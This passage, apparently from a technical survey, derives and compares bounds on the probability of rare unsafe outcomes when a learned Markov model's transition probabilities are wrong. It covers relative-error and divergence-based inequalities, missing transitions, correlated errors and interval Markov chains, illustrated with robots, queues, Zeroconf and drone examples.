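$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2|S|} - 1.$$

Besides reaching an unsafe state, the theorem covers rules about endless runs, such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again". The proof treats discounting as a chance of stopping at each step, so the discounted share of time in a state becomes the probability of stopping there, and the Freidlin-Wentzell formula applies. The bound doesn't depend on the discount factor, so it still holds as that factor approaches 1, whereas the bound in the simulation lemma grows without limit. Chatterjee also extends the theorem to decision processes, where it bounds the change in the best achievable probability. The best policy for one environment can also be used in the other, and the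 theorem for chains limits how much worse it can do there.

With ten states, errors of 1% give a bound of 0.22 on the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Errors of 10% give 5.7, which is vacuous because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The proof first bounds the ratio of the two probabilities, then replaces the smaller one with 1 to bound their absolute difference. That replacement loses the ratio bound's information about rare outcomes. With errors of 10%, the ratio is at most 6.7, so a one-in-a-million risk stays below seven in a million.

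The formula also supports a stronger statement about the odds, $h/(1-h)$. The odds equal the total weight leading to unsafe states divided by the total weight leading to harmless ones. This is again a ratio of two sums with non-negative terms, so the odds are right within $(1+\varepsilon)^{2n}$ too. Multiplying odds can never push a probability above 1, and a little algebra shows that the absolute error is at most

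$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^n-1}{(1+\varepsilon)^n+1}.$$

The next table compares these bounds for ten non-absorbing states, using 10 for $|S|$ in Chatterjee's bound.

| Error in each transition | Chatterjee's absolute bound | Factor for the odds | Absolute bound from the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 6.7 | 0.44 |
| Factor of 2 | about 1 million | about 1 million | 0.998 |

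In the last row, ten states each have probabilities that are right only within a factor of two, so an estimated risk of one in a million is compatible with a true risk of about 50%. Something close to this can happen when a failure requires ten unlikely steps in a row and the model underestimates all of them. Chatterjee uses a random walk on a line to show that, for small errors, the bound must grow in proportion to the number of states.

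Adding memory to the state therefore loosens the bound, which it didn't do for absolute bounds. Seaquest's surfacing rule turns ten game states into about 300 pairs of game state and memory state. With errors of 1%, the bound then allows the estimated risk to be off by a factor of about 390. If the horizon is fixed at $H$ steps, the probability of any particular path is a product of $H$ transition probabilities, so the risk is right within a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^H$, as long as the probabilities of staying put are also right within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. For 30 steps and errors of 1%, this factor is 1.35.

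Merging states can also reduce the exponent. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, look for pairs of states that behave identically whatever the transition probabilities are. Two different states qualify if they carry the same label and every successor of one is equivalent to every successor of the other. If the labels mark the unsafe states, equivalent states always have the same risk, so an analyst can merge them and use the smaller number of states as $n$. Fatmi and colleagues prove that if two states stay equivalent under all sufficiently small changes to the probabilities, they stay equivalent under changes of any size. Their method requires only a list of the possible transitions, which the bound on relative error also requires.

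### Transitions that the model lacks

Chatterjee's two-state chain shows why the formula needs the real chain and the model to have the same support. The real chain moves from the first state to the second with probability $\varepsilon$, and the model lacks this transition. The real chain has a single selection, with weight $\varepsilon$, so the formula gives the probability of reaching the second state as $\varepsilon/\varepsilon = 1$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. In the model the same expression is $0/0$, so the formula doesn't apply, and the probability is 0.

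The jump from 0 to 1 occurs because the missing transition is the only way out of the first state. Suppose instead that the run also finishes with probability 0.001 per step, and that the model omits a transition to failure that has probability 0.00001 per step. The model's risk is 0 and the true risk is about 1%. The absolute error is modest and approaches 0 as the missing probability does. The relative error is still infinite, and an overseer can't use the model to tell a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred.

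A finite horizon restores continuity even when the missing transition is the only way out. The probability $h_H$ is a sum of products of transition probabilities, with no division, so a small enough change in those probabilities causes only a small change in $h_H$. In Chatterjee's chain, the risk over $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. But the longer the horizon, the smaller the change must be. If the missing transition has a probability of one in a million, the risk is 0.1% over a thousand steps, 63% over a million and 99.995% over ten million.

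Some missing transitions are almost harmless. Thiede and colleagues extend O'Cinneide's theorem to chains with different supports, and their extension helps to identify these cases. Suppose the model lacks a transition from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability $\alpha$, and wrongly assigns that probability to staying in $i$. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability, in the model, that a run starting in $i$ visits $j$ before it is next in $i$. Applying their theorem to the restarted chain shows that the missing transition changes the odds of an unsafe outcome by at most a factor of

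$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{q_{ij}}.$$

For instance, a robot in a corridor might have probability 0.1 of reaching the stairwell through a landing before it is next in the corridor. If the model lacks a direct door to the stairwell that the robot uses with probability 0.0001, the odds change by at most 0.1%. But if the model has no other route from the corridor to the stairwell, $q_{ij}$ is 0 and there is no bound. The missing transitions that matter most are therefore those that lead to places unreachable in the model.

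The way people record data can also hide a transition. Tuchkov, Evans and colleagues (2025) study models of molecules in *Error Breakdown and Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamical Quantities in Markov State Models*. A central quantity in that field is the committor, the probability of reaching one set of states before another. If the first set is "unsafe" and the second is "finished", the committor is $h$. Chemists usually build such a model by comparing the molecule's state at the start and end of a fixed interval. If the molecule enters and leaves a set within the interval, the comparison misses the visit. Similarly, a robot could enter and leave a forbidden zone between two log entries. Tuchkov and colleagues test a remedy, the stopped-process estimator, which ends each recorded trajectory the first time it enters either set. This removes the bias from missed visits, whatever the length of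 the interval.

### Large errors in rarely visited states

Requiring every transition probability to be right within a factor seems too strict, because a state that runs rarely visit shouldn't matter much. Solan and Vieille (2018) make this precise in *Perturbed Markov Chains*. They assume a chain that can get from any state to any other, which the restarted chain usually can. Let $\mu_s$ be the long-run share of time in state $s$, and let $q(t\,|\,s)$ and $\hat q(t\,|\,s)$ be the probabilities of moving from $s$ to $t$ in the two chains. Let $\zeta$ be the lowest long-run frequency, over all groups of states, with which the chain leaves a group, which measures how isolated the most isolated group is.

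The second chain is $(\varepsilon,\beta)$-close to the first if

$$\left|1-\frac{\hat q(t\,|\,s)}{q(t\,|\,s)}\right| \le \beta \quad\text{whenever}\quad \mu_s\,q(t\,|\,s)\ge\varepsilon\zeta \ \text{ or } \ \mu_s\,\hat q(t\,|\,s)\ge\varepsilon\zeta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a frequency threshold, not an error. Transitions above the threshold in either chain must have a relative error of at most $\beta$. Other transitions may have any error, and may even be missing from one of the chains.

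In the restarted chain, $\zeta$ cannot exceed the frequency of failure, because the unsafe states form a group that the chain leaves once per failure. The condition therefore exempts only errors in transitions that are much rarer than failure, so a model cannot omit failure just because it is rare.

Solan and Vieille illustrate the condition with two chains on the same three states. From state 1, the first chain moves to state 3 with a small probability $\delta$ and otherwise to state 2. From state 2 or 3, it always returns to state 1. The second chain differs only in state 3, where it moves to state 2 with probability $\eta$ and otherwise returns to state 1. The first chain never moves from state 3 to state 2, so O'Cinneide's theorem doesn't apply. Cho and Meyer's bound on the relative error in the long-run share of state 3 is proportional to $\eta/\delta$, so it grows as state 3 becomes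 rarer. Solan and Vieille's bound is a constant times $\eta$, whatever $\delta$ is.

The constant, however, is enormous. Their theorems contain the number

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{|S|-1}\binom{|S|}{k}k^{|S|},$$

which is an upper limit on how many selections the proof has to consider. For three states it is $3\times 1 + 3\times 8 = 27$. The threshold $\varepsilon$ must be below $\beta(1-\beta)/(L|S|^4)$, which for three states is about $\beta/2187$. Following the constants through, the bound on the relative error in the example comes to roughly a million times $\eta$. So it improves on Cho and Meyer's only if $\delta$ is below about one in a million. The actual relative error is about $\eta\delta/2$, far smaller than either bound.

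Under their theorem on exit probabilities, the one that applies directly to safety, the probability of leaving a group of states through a particular exit changes by less than $12\beta L$. (The paper prints the Freidlin-Wentzell formula for this probability inverted, but the proof uses the correct form.) For three states, $L$ is 27 and the bound is $324\beta$. A 1% error in the frequent transitions puts this bound above 1, where it rules nothing out. Guaranteeing the exit probability to within one percentage point requires $\beta$ of about 0.00003. $L$ rises to 424 with four states, 7,875 with five, and about 130 billion with ten. The theorem proves that large errors in rare transitions can be harmless, but its bound is too loose to certify a model of realistic size.

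A simpler argument gives a more practical bound. Let $B$ be a set of states in which the model may be completely wrong, and let $p_B$ be the probability that a run in the model ever enters $B$. Suppose that everywhere else the model has the right support and is right within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. First correct the model inside $B$ only. Nothing changes for a run until it enters $B$, so this moves the risk by at most $p_B$. The remaining errors are all relative, and the earlier bound covers them. Together,

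$$h \le (1+\varepsilon)^{2n}\,(\hat h + p_B).$$

With ten states, relative errors of 1% in the transitions, an estimated risk of 1% and a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering $B$, the true risk is at most 1.23%. The same bound cannot show that a risk is as low as one in a million, because the chance of entering $B$ is a hundred times larger than that.

Rarely visited states also tend to have the least data, and so the largest relative errors. Tuchkov and colleagues find that where the recorded trajectories start strongly affects the error in the committor. A chemist can start simulations in a rarely visited state, but someone who collects data from a robot at work has much less choice about where trajectories start.

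### A factor of two in the running example

The running example has a single non-absorbing state. The model's chance of failure is 0.00001 per step and its chance of finishing is 0.001, so the odds of an unsafe outcome are exactly 1 to 100. If the true chance of failure is within a factor of two of the model's and the chance of finishing is exact, the odds are at most 2 to 100, and the risk is at most 1.96%. For a fixed run of 1,000 steps, the risk is at most 1.98%, compared with the 63.6% bound from a test with an absolute accuracy of 0.001.

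If the chance of finishing is also accurate only to within a factor of two, the odds can double again, and the risk is at most 3.8%. The method also works for large errors. If the true chance of finishing is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the model is wrong by a factor of ten, and the odds rise from 1:100 to 1:10. This gives a risk of 9.1%, which is exactly the true risk.

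## Inequalities for rare unsafe events

Few learned models come with a guarantee on the relative error of each transition. Their developers usually know the model's average log-loss on real runs instead (log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened). If this average is close to the best achievable, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is small, but this only weakly limits the probability of a rare event.

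### What a good average score allows

Let $p$ be the true distribution over whole runs under a fixed policy, and $\hat p$ the model's. The risks $h$ and $\hat h$ are the probabilities that these two distributions give to the set of unsafe runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns rare outputs of language models, splits the divergence exactly into a part about whether the event happens and a part about everything else:

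$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = h\ln\frac{h}{\hat h} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-\hat h} + h\,K_{\text{unsafe}} + (1-h)\,K_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the divergence between the two distributions given that the run is unsafe, and $K_{\text{safe}}$ is the same for safe runs. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms, which sum to the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, never exceed the total.

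Suppose the total is 0.1 nats (the unit for divergences in natural logarithms) and the model gives the unsafe event a probability of one in a million. The largest $h$ that satisfies the inequality is 0.0119, so the true probability could be as high as about 1.2%, or about 12,000 times the estimate. The true probability reaches this limit if every unsafe run is about 12,000 times as probable as it is under the model and every safe run is about 1.2% less probable.

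The limit is this loose because the model's error increases its loss only when a failure occurs. Each failure adds about 9.4 nats, or 0.11 nats when averaged over all runs, and the model's overconfidence on safe runs lowers that average by 0.01. A smaller estimate barely tightens the limit, because the loss depends on the estimate's logarithm. If the model puts the event's probability at one in a billion, the true probability can still be 0.68%.

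*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves a similar result for risk scores, which measure how close a system comes to failure on an input. The proof takes a distribution of scores with an exponential tail and mixes in a rare group of much higher scores. In one example, the divergence between the original distribution and the mixture is below 0.00004 nats, yet one input in 500,000 from the mixture reaches a score that one in 22 billion would reach under the original.

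### Giving more weight to the runs a model underestimates

The likelihood ratio of a run $x$ is $p(x)/\hat p(x)$, the factor by which the model underestimates the run's probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over real runs, and a few very large ratios barely change that average. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* that a bound for rare events requires controlling all the moments of the logarithm, which Rényi divergences of order above 1 do.

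Order two needs only the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Let $A$ be the set of unsafe runs. Then

$$h=\sum_{x\in A}\sqrt{\hat p(x)}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{\sqrt{\hat p(x)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{x\in A}\hat p(x)}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x\in A}\frac{p(x)^2}{\hat p(x)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\hat h\,e^{D_2}}.$$

The last step extends the second sum from the unsafe runs to all runs, which can only increase it. The full sum is the mean squared likelihood ratio over the model's runs, and its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order two, $D_2$. If the mean squared ratio is 1.25, an event with a probability of one in a million under the model has a true probability of at most $\sqrt{1.25\times 10^{-6}}$, or about 0.11%. The Rényi divergence is then 0.22 nats. With a Kullback-Leibler divergence of the same size, the true probability could be as high as 2.4%.

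Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, prove the inequality for every order $\alpha$ above 1, with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy-Schwarz. They also swap the two distributions to get a lower bound. (Their divergence has an extra factor of $1/\alpha$. With the definition from the first section, their inequality 2.9 takes the form below, where $\beta$ is also above 1.)

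$$\hat h^{\,\beta/(\beta-1)}\,e^{-D_\beta(\hat p\,\|\,p)}\;\le\; h\;\le\;\left(\hat h\,e^{D_\alpha(p\,\|\,\hat p)}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

At order two, the exponent $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ is one half, so a small estimate guarantees only that the true probability is at most about the estimate's square root. This loss is partly unavoidable. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) studies heavy-tailed distributions, whose tail probabilities fall like a power of the threshold. Within a given divergence of order $p$ from such a distribution, it finds others whose tails fall with a power only about $(p-1)/p$ times the original.

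For common events, though, the inequality is looser than necessary. Even if the divergence is zero, the order-two bound allows a true probability of 10% for an event to which the model assigns a probability of 1%. Birrell and colleagues find that the Kullback-Leibler bound is better for common events and the Rényi bounds are better for sufficiently rare ones, and they suggest computing both and using the smaller. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, choose the order that gives the tightest bound for each event.

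An analyst can also remove the slack by keeping the safe runs in the calculation, as in the two-coin argument. For order two this gives

$$|h-\hat h|\;\le\;\sqrt{(e^{D_2}-1)\,\hat h\,(1-\hat h)}.$$

With a mean squared ratio of 1.25, the true probability of the one-in-a-million event is now at most 0.05%, and no smaller limit is possible. The next table gives the highest possible true probability at several orders for a total divergence of 0.1 nats, with the safe runs included.

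| Order of the divergence | Model's estimate is 1% | Model's estimate is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kullback-Leibler) | 8.1% | 11,900 in a million |
| 2 | 4.2% | 325 in a million |
| 10 | 1.7% | 4.1 in a million |
| Infinite | 1.1% | 1.1 in a million |

The rows require different amounts of knowledge, because a limit of 0.1 nats is a much stronger condition at order ten than at order one. The choice of order changes the bound by a factor of about seven for the 1% event and more than ten thousand for the one-in-a-million event.

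The last row covers a bounded likelihood ratio. If no run is more than $B$ times as probable in reality as in the model, then summing the probabilities of the unsafe runs gives $h\le B\hat h$. This bound is purely relative, so it works equally well however rare the event is. Dupuis and colleagues consider it crude because the single worst run determines $B$, even if that run is harmless or almost never happens. For a fixed horizon $H$, transition probabilities that are accurate within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ give $B=(1+\varepsilon)^H$, which is the bound from the previous section.

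### From one step to a whole run

All these inequalities use the divergence between distributions over whole runs, but tests of a model usually measure its error one step at a time. If the steps are independent in both the model and reality, the Rényi divergence of the run is the sum of the Rényi divergences of its steps.

The true process may, however, have dependencies that the model lacks. Suppose that after every possible history, the true distribution of the next state has a divergence of order two of at most $d$ from the model's. The mean squared likelihood ratio of a run is a sum over all sequences of states. Summing over the last state first, with the history held fixed, gives a factor of at most $e^d$. Each earlier step also gives a factor of at most $e^d$, so the total is at most $e^{Hd}$ and the run's divergence is at most $Hd$. The same argument works for other orders and does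 not require the true process to be a Markov chain.

The bound therefore covers correlated errors, but they make $d$ larger. If a robot's model underestimates how slippery the floor is, the limit $d$ also has to hold after the robot has skidded twice, when a third skid is much more likely than the model predicts. Errors after unusual histories have less effect on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a run, it equals the sum of the per-step divergences averaged over real histories, so each history is weighted by its probability.

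Atar and colleagues consider a quantity that wanders at random for one unit of time (as a standard Brownian motion), where the event is that it rises above 4. The model has no drift and puts the probability at 0.0063%. The true process may have a drift of up to 0.1 in either direction, which can depend on the current position. The divergence of order $\alpha$ is then at most $0.005\alpha$. The bound is tightest at an order of about 44, where it limits the true probability to 0.0098%. This is close to the exact value of 0.0094% for a constant upward drift of 0.1. A bound based only on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is at most 0.005 nats, would allow a true probability of up to 0.20%.

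They also apply the inequality to a queue that overflows. The server can handle two customers per time slot, and in the model the number of arrivals per slot is Poisson with mean one. The queue overflows if it exceeds $n$ customers at some point in the first $n$ slots. For large $n$, the model's overflow probability falls by a factor of 3.5 each time $n$ rises by one. If the true arrival rate is 1.1, the best Rényi bound guarantees that the probability falls by a factor of at least 2.9, and the exact factor is 3.0. The guarantee also covers independent arrivals that aren't Poisson, if their divergence from the model at the chosen order (about 11) is no larger than in the rate-1.1 case.

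The bound stays useful in the queue because overflow gets rarer as $n$ grows, which offsets the growing divergence. But for a robot, a longer mission raises both the estimated risk and the divergence. At every order, the bound becomes vacuous once the total divergence reaches $\ln(1/\hat h)$, which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event and 4.6 nats for a 1% event. Over the 1,000 steps of the running example, the limit for a 1% event is less than 0.005 nats per step.

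If the true chance of failure in that example is 0.00002 per step instead of 0.00001, the divergence of order two is 0.00001 per step and 0.01 for the run. The version of the bound that keeps the safe runs then limits the true risk to 1.99%, compared with an exact risk of 1.98%. If the true chance is 0.00101 per step, the divergence is 0.095 per step, or up to 95 nats for the run, and the bound is vacuous.

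### Which parameters a rare event depends on

A model often has many uncertain parameters, and only some of them affect the risk. Dupuis and colleagues measure a parameter's effect with a sensitivity index, the derivative of $\ln \hat h$ with respect to that parameter. An index of 5 means that raising the parameter by 0.01 raises the risk by about 5%. Each run has a score $W$, the derivative of the logarithm of the run's probability with respect to the parameter, and the index is the average of $W$ over runs in which the event happens. Calculating the index directly therefore requires simulating the rare event.

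The usual alternative, a bound of the Cramér-Rao type, uses only the variance of $W$ over ordinary runs. But it grows like $1/\sqrt{\hat h}$ as the event becomes rarer, so it is nearly useless here. Dupuis and colleagues instead apply the Rényi inequality to two models whose parameters differ by a small amount, and let that amount shrink to zero while the order grows. The result is

$$\frac{d\ln\hat h}{d\theta}\;\le\;\inf_{a>0}\frac{\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{aW}\right]+\ln(1/\hat h)}{a},$$

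where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over all runs of the model. There is a matching lower bound.

For example, suppose that a bridge fails if the load exceeds some limit, that the load has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the model puts failure at one in a million. With respect to the mean load, the exact index is 4.95. The new bound is $\sqrt{2\ln 10^6}$, or 5.26, and the Cramér-Rao bound is 1,000. (The paper prints $\sqrt{2M+1}$ for this case, with $M=\ln(1/\hat h)$, but its own equations give $\sqrt{2M}$.)

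The paper's numerical test uses a Markov chain with five states, numbered from −2 to 2, and three uncertain transition probabilities. The rare event is that the average state over a long run takes an unusual value. The plotted bounds stay close to the exact sensitivities for a range of such values and several settings of the three probabilities.

One calculation covers every event whose probability is at or above a chosen threshold, so an analyst can use it to find the parameters that don't need a more accurate estimate. However, the index is a derivative, so it describes only the effects of small errors. For a parameter that may be wrong by a factor of ten, the analyst has to use the full inequality.

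### Putting a number on the divergence

All of these bounds require the divergence between the model and the environment, whose true probabilities are unknown. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), on the training of language models, notes that the Kullback-Leibler divergence can't be estimated in general for this reason. The average log-loss can be measured and is an upper limit on the divergence, but it includes the environment's own randomness. If each step involves something as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 nats per step. After 20 steps the total passes 13.8 nats, which is too high to give any bound for a one-in-a-million event.

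Higher orders are even harder to estimate from data, because they depend on runs that almost never occur. Suppose the model's probability of failure is one in a million and the true probability is 500 in a million. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 500, and failures add 0.25 to the mean squared ratio, which accounts for its entire excess over 1. Yet there is a 61% chance that a log of 1,000 real runs contains no failures and so shows no sign of the model's error.

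Birrell and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that large likelihood ratios become rarer according to a power law. They fitted a distribution to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed early. By resampling the data, they estimated a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.074 nats, though they knew of no estimator with a rigorous guarantee for this case. They used this estimate to fix the power law's one free parameter. The resulting bound on the average failure rate was 0.00194 per charging cycle, 27% above the fitted model's rate of 0.00153. The bound is reliable only if the assumed power law is accurate.

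Extrapolating a tail from ordinary data can produce large errors. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on toxic prompts, scoring each prompt's risk as the probability of an offensive first word. They used the highest scores among 44 prompts to forecast the highest score in larger sets. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some set sizes. At the worst size, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

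The divergence is infinite if the model rules out something that can happen, and above order 1 it can be infinite even if the model rules out nothing. *Robust bounds and optimization at the large deviations scale for queueing models* (Atar, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2020) uses queues with exponential service times as a reference for bounding more complicated queues. It also mentions a study of call centres in which a lognormal distribution fitted the service times well. Very long calls are so much more common under a lognormal distribution than under an exponential one that the divergence of the lognormal from any exponential is infinite at every order above 1, although the Kullback-Leibler divergence is finite.

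Reversing the divergence can keep it finite when the model gives zero probability to an event that can occur. *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations* (2026), which estimates the probabilities of extreme values in a simple chaotic system, reverses it because its estimates sometimes have this problem. But the reversed divergence averages over the model's runs, in which the missing event never happens, so it can be small even when the event is fairly likely. If the model gives an event zero probability, a reversed divergence of 0.1 nats is compatible with a true probability as high as 9.5%.

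Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It can be finite even if the model rules out real events. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) calculates the highest probability of a rare event among all distributions within a given distance of the model. This worst case equals the model's probability of a larger event, which also includes outcomes close to the original event. An engineer may find it easier to judge how far off a measured load could be than a likelihood ratio. But a small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee an accurate tail either. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example with the rare group of high scores, the distance is below 0.00005.

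## Calculations with errors shared between states

The bounds so far assume the worst correlation between a model's errors, so they hold for any correlation. To be more precise, an analyst needs to know how strongly the risk depends on each transition and how the errors in different transitions vary together.

### The variance of the estimated risk

Suppose the analyst treats each true transition probability as uncertain, with the model's value as its average. Let $d(s,s')$ be the true probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ minus the model's. The first-order version of the exact identity, which uses the model's own visits and risks throughout, is

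$$h-\hat h\;\approx\;\sum_{s}\hat N_s\sum_{s'} d(s,s')\,\hat h(s').$$

Here $h$ and $\hat h$ on the left are the risks from the starting state, and $\hat N_s$ is the expected number of visits to $s$. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of errors, so its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(h)\;\approx\;\sum_{s,s'}\sum_{t,t'}\hat N_s\,\hat h(s')\,\hat N_t\,\hat h(t')\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(d(s,s'),\,d(t,t')\big).$$

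If there are $n$ states, $n$ of the pairs $(s,t)$ match a state with itself and $n(n-1)$ match two different states. With many states, even a weak correlation between errors in different states can therefore contribute more to the variance than the individual errors do.

Errors in the transition probabilities out of a single state are always correlated, because they must add up to zero. Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, derive the same first-order formula and test it on a frog that hops between four rocks. They calculate the probability that the frog reaches the fourth rock without landing on the third, when only the hops from the first rock are uncertain. The model gives 0.5. If 0.002 of the probability of the hops from the first rock moves from the third rock to the fourth, the result rises by 0.00125. If the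 same amount moves in equal parts from the first two rocks to the last two, the result doesn't change, because the frog's average chance of success is one half from either pair.

### A random walk with a small error at every state

Suppose a vehicle moves along a line of positions numbered 0 to 100. It starts at 50 and moves one position left or right at each step. Position 0 is a safe exit and position 100 is a cliff. The model gives both directions a probability of 0.5, so the risk from position $s$ is $s/100$, or 0.5 from the start. On average, a run in the model lasts 2,500 steps, visiting the middle position 50 times and the positions next to the ends once each.

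If the true probability of moving right from position $s$ is $0.5+\delta_s$, the first-order formula becomes

$$h \approx 0.5 + \sum_{s=1}^{99} 0.02\,\min(s,\,100-s)\,\delta_s.$$

The coefficients add up to 50. If every $\delta_s$ is 0.01, the formula predicts a risk of 1.0. The true risk has an exact formula, known from the problem of the gambler's ruin:

$$h=\frac{1}{1+(0.49/0.51)^{50}}=0.88.$$

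If instead each $\delta_s$ is 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, independently of the others, the errors mostly cancel. The standard deviation of their sum is 0.01 times the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, or 0.058. This assumes that nobody chose the plan for its low estimated risk. If the errors alternate, with 0.01 at even positions and −0.01 at odd ones, they cancel and the true risk is exactly 0.5.

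In all three cases the total variation distance is 0.01 at every position, so a bound that uses only this distance is the same for all three. Such a bound is vacuous here, since the expected absorption time multiplied by the error is 25, and two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

Between independent errors and identical ones, the typical shift depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the errors at any two positions. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the first-order standard deviation of the risk is

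$$0.01\sqrt{33.3\,(1-\rho)+2500\,\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.01 between the errors at different positions raises the uncertainty in the risk from 0.058 to 0.076. A correlation of 0.1 almost triples it, to 0.167, although an analyst who compared the errors at two positions would hardly notice a correlation that small.

The next table shows how the linear formula performs when every position has the same error.

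| Error at every position | Risk from the linear formula | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0.005 | 0.750 | 0.731 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.881 |
| 0.02 | 1.500 | 0.982 |

The formula fails when the total shift is large. Correlation between errors makes the shift larger, but it doesn't by itself make the formula wrong, since the errors are perfectly correlated in every row and the formula is accurate in the first. Independent errors also make it fail if they are big enough. With random errors of 0.1 at each position, the formula gives a typical shift of 0.58, but the risk can't move by more than 0.5 in either direction.

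The formula fails because it uses the model's risks, which rise by 0.01 per position all along the line. When every error is 0.01 to the right, the true risk is already high in the middle of the line, so it rises more slowly there. Moving from position 49 to 51 adds 0.011 to the true risk instead of the model's 0.02.

### A linear range for errors in the worst direction

Su and Rosenblum turn the first-order formula into a range by calculating a condition number for each uncertain distribution. The condition number is half the expected number of visits to the state, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest risk among its next states. The analyst multiplies each condition number by the error in its distribution, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and adds the results across distributions. Adding them assumes that every error moves the risk in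 the same direction. For the random walk with errors of 0.01, this gives 0.5, the same as the linear formula gives for identical errors.

Their second case study is Zeroconf, a protocol by which a new device on a network chooses its own address. In their version, the address is already in use with probability 0.2. The device sends up to four probes to find out, and each probe or its reply is lost with probability 0.25. If a reply arrives, the device starts again with another address. If all four are lost, it keeps an address that belongs to another device. The model's probability of this collision is

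$$\frac{0.2\times0.25^4}{0.8+0.2\times0.25^4}=0.098\%.$$

Su and Rosenblum change the loss rate for all four probes at once, since the same noisy channel carries them. With a loss rate of 0.253, the probability of a collision rises by 0.0048 percentage points, slightly more than the linear limit of 0.0047. Su and Rosenblum conclude that the condition numbers predict the bounds "adequately, although not rigorously". This is fair for small errors, but the risk depends on the fourth power of the loss rate, so a linear formula underestimates it when the error is large. If the true loss rate is 0.5, the formula predicts a collision probability of 0.49%, and the true one is 1.54%.

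If each probe had its own independent error of the same size, the typical shift would be half as large for small errors.

### The highest risk over a set of models

For large errors, an analyst can give up the linear formula and calculate the highest and lowest risk over a whole set of models. In an interval Markov chain, each transition probability is known only to lie in some interval. The set $\mathcal P_s$ contains every next-state distribution for state $s$ that respects these intervals. The highest risk then satisfies

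$$\bar h(s)=\max_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bar h(s')$$

at every state where the run continues, with $\bar h=1$ at unsafe states and 0 at harmless ones. The maximum is easy to find. Give every next state its lowest allowed probability, then give as much as possible of what remains to the riskiest next state, then to the second riskiest, and so on. Starting with zero for the unknown risks and repeating this for all states brings the values closer and closer to the highest risk.

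The method works because an interval Markov chain is rectangular, meaning that the choice of distribution at one state doesn't restrict the choice at another. Grand-Clément describes it as a Markov decision process for an imagined adversary whose actions are the allowed distributions. An ordinary policy also chooses an action at each state separately, so the usual algorithms for finding the best policy can find the worst model. A single model is the worst for every starting state. In a robust Markov decision process, a planner also looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

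A rectangular set contains every combination of the errors allowed at each state. So if the true distribution at each state lies within that state's set, the calculated range contains the true risk, however the errors are correlated.

For a fixed horizon, the same calculation runs backwards from the last step, and the worst distribution at a state may differ from step to step. The range therefore also covers an environment that changes during the run. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (Škulj, 2018) gives an example of how fast such a range can grow. In a three-state chain with wide intervals (one is 0.33 to 0.67), the probability of being in the first state lies between 0.33 and 0.38 at the start and between 0.20 and 0.53 after three steps.

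Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) apply interval models to learned dynamics in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*. They divide the safe region into cells and fit a Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, to noisy observations of the system. A theorem gives a bound on the fitted function's error that holds with a chosen probability. They use this bound to derive an interval for the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell.

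In their setting the true dynamics contain no randomness, so these probabilities express doubt about a single fixed function. The interval model treats this doubt as if the function were drawn again independently at every step. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the function keeps the system inside a certain cell. The system then has a 90% chance of staying there forever, but over ten steps a lower limit of 90% per step becomes $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. That is still a valid lower limit, though too cautious. An upper limit of 90% per step would also become 35%, which would be wrong because the true probability is higher.

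### When the rectangular range is too wide

Suppose a drone has to pass through two gaps. At each gap, the wind comes from the left with probability $\theta$ and otherwise from the right. The drone crashes if the wind comes from the left at the first gap and from the right at the second, so the risk is $\theta(1-\theta)$. If $\theta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the risk is between 0.24 and 0.25, so the uncertainty about $\theta$ hardly affects the risk.

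A rectangular set allows a different $\theta$ at each gap, so its risk ranges from $0.4\times0.4=0.16$ to $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. This range is 20 times as wide as the true one because the set includes models in which the wind usually comes from the left at one gap and from the right at the other.

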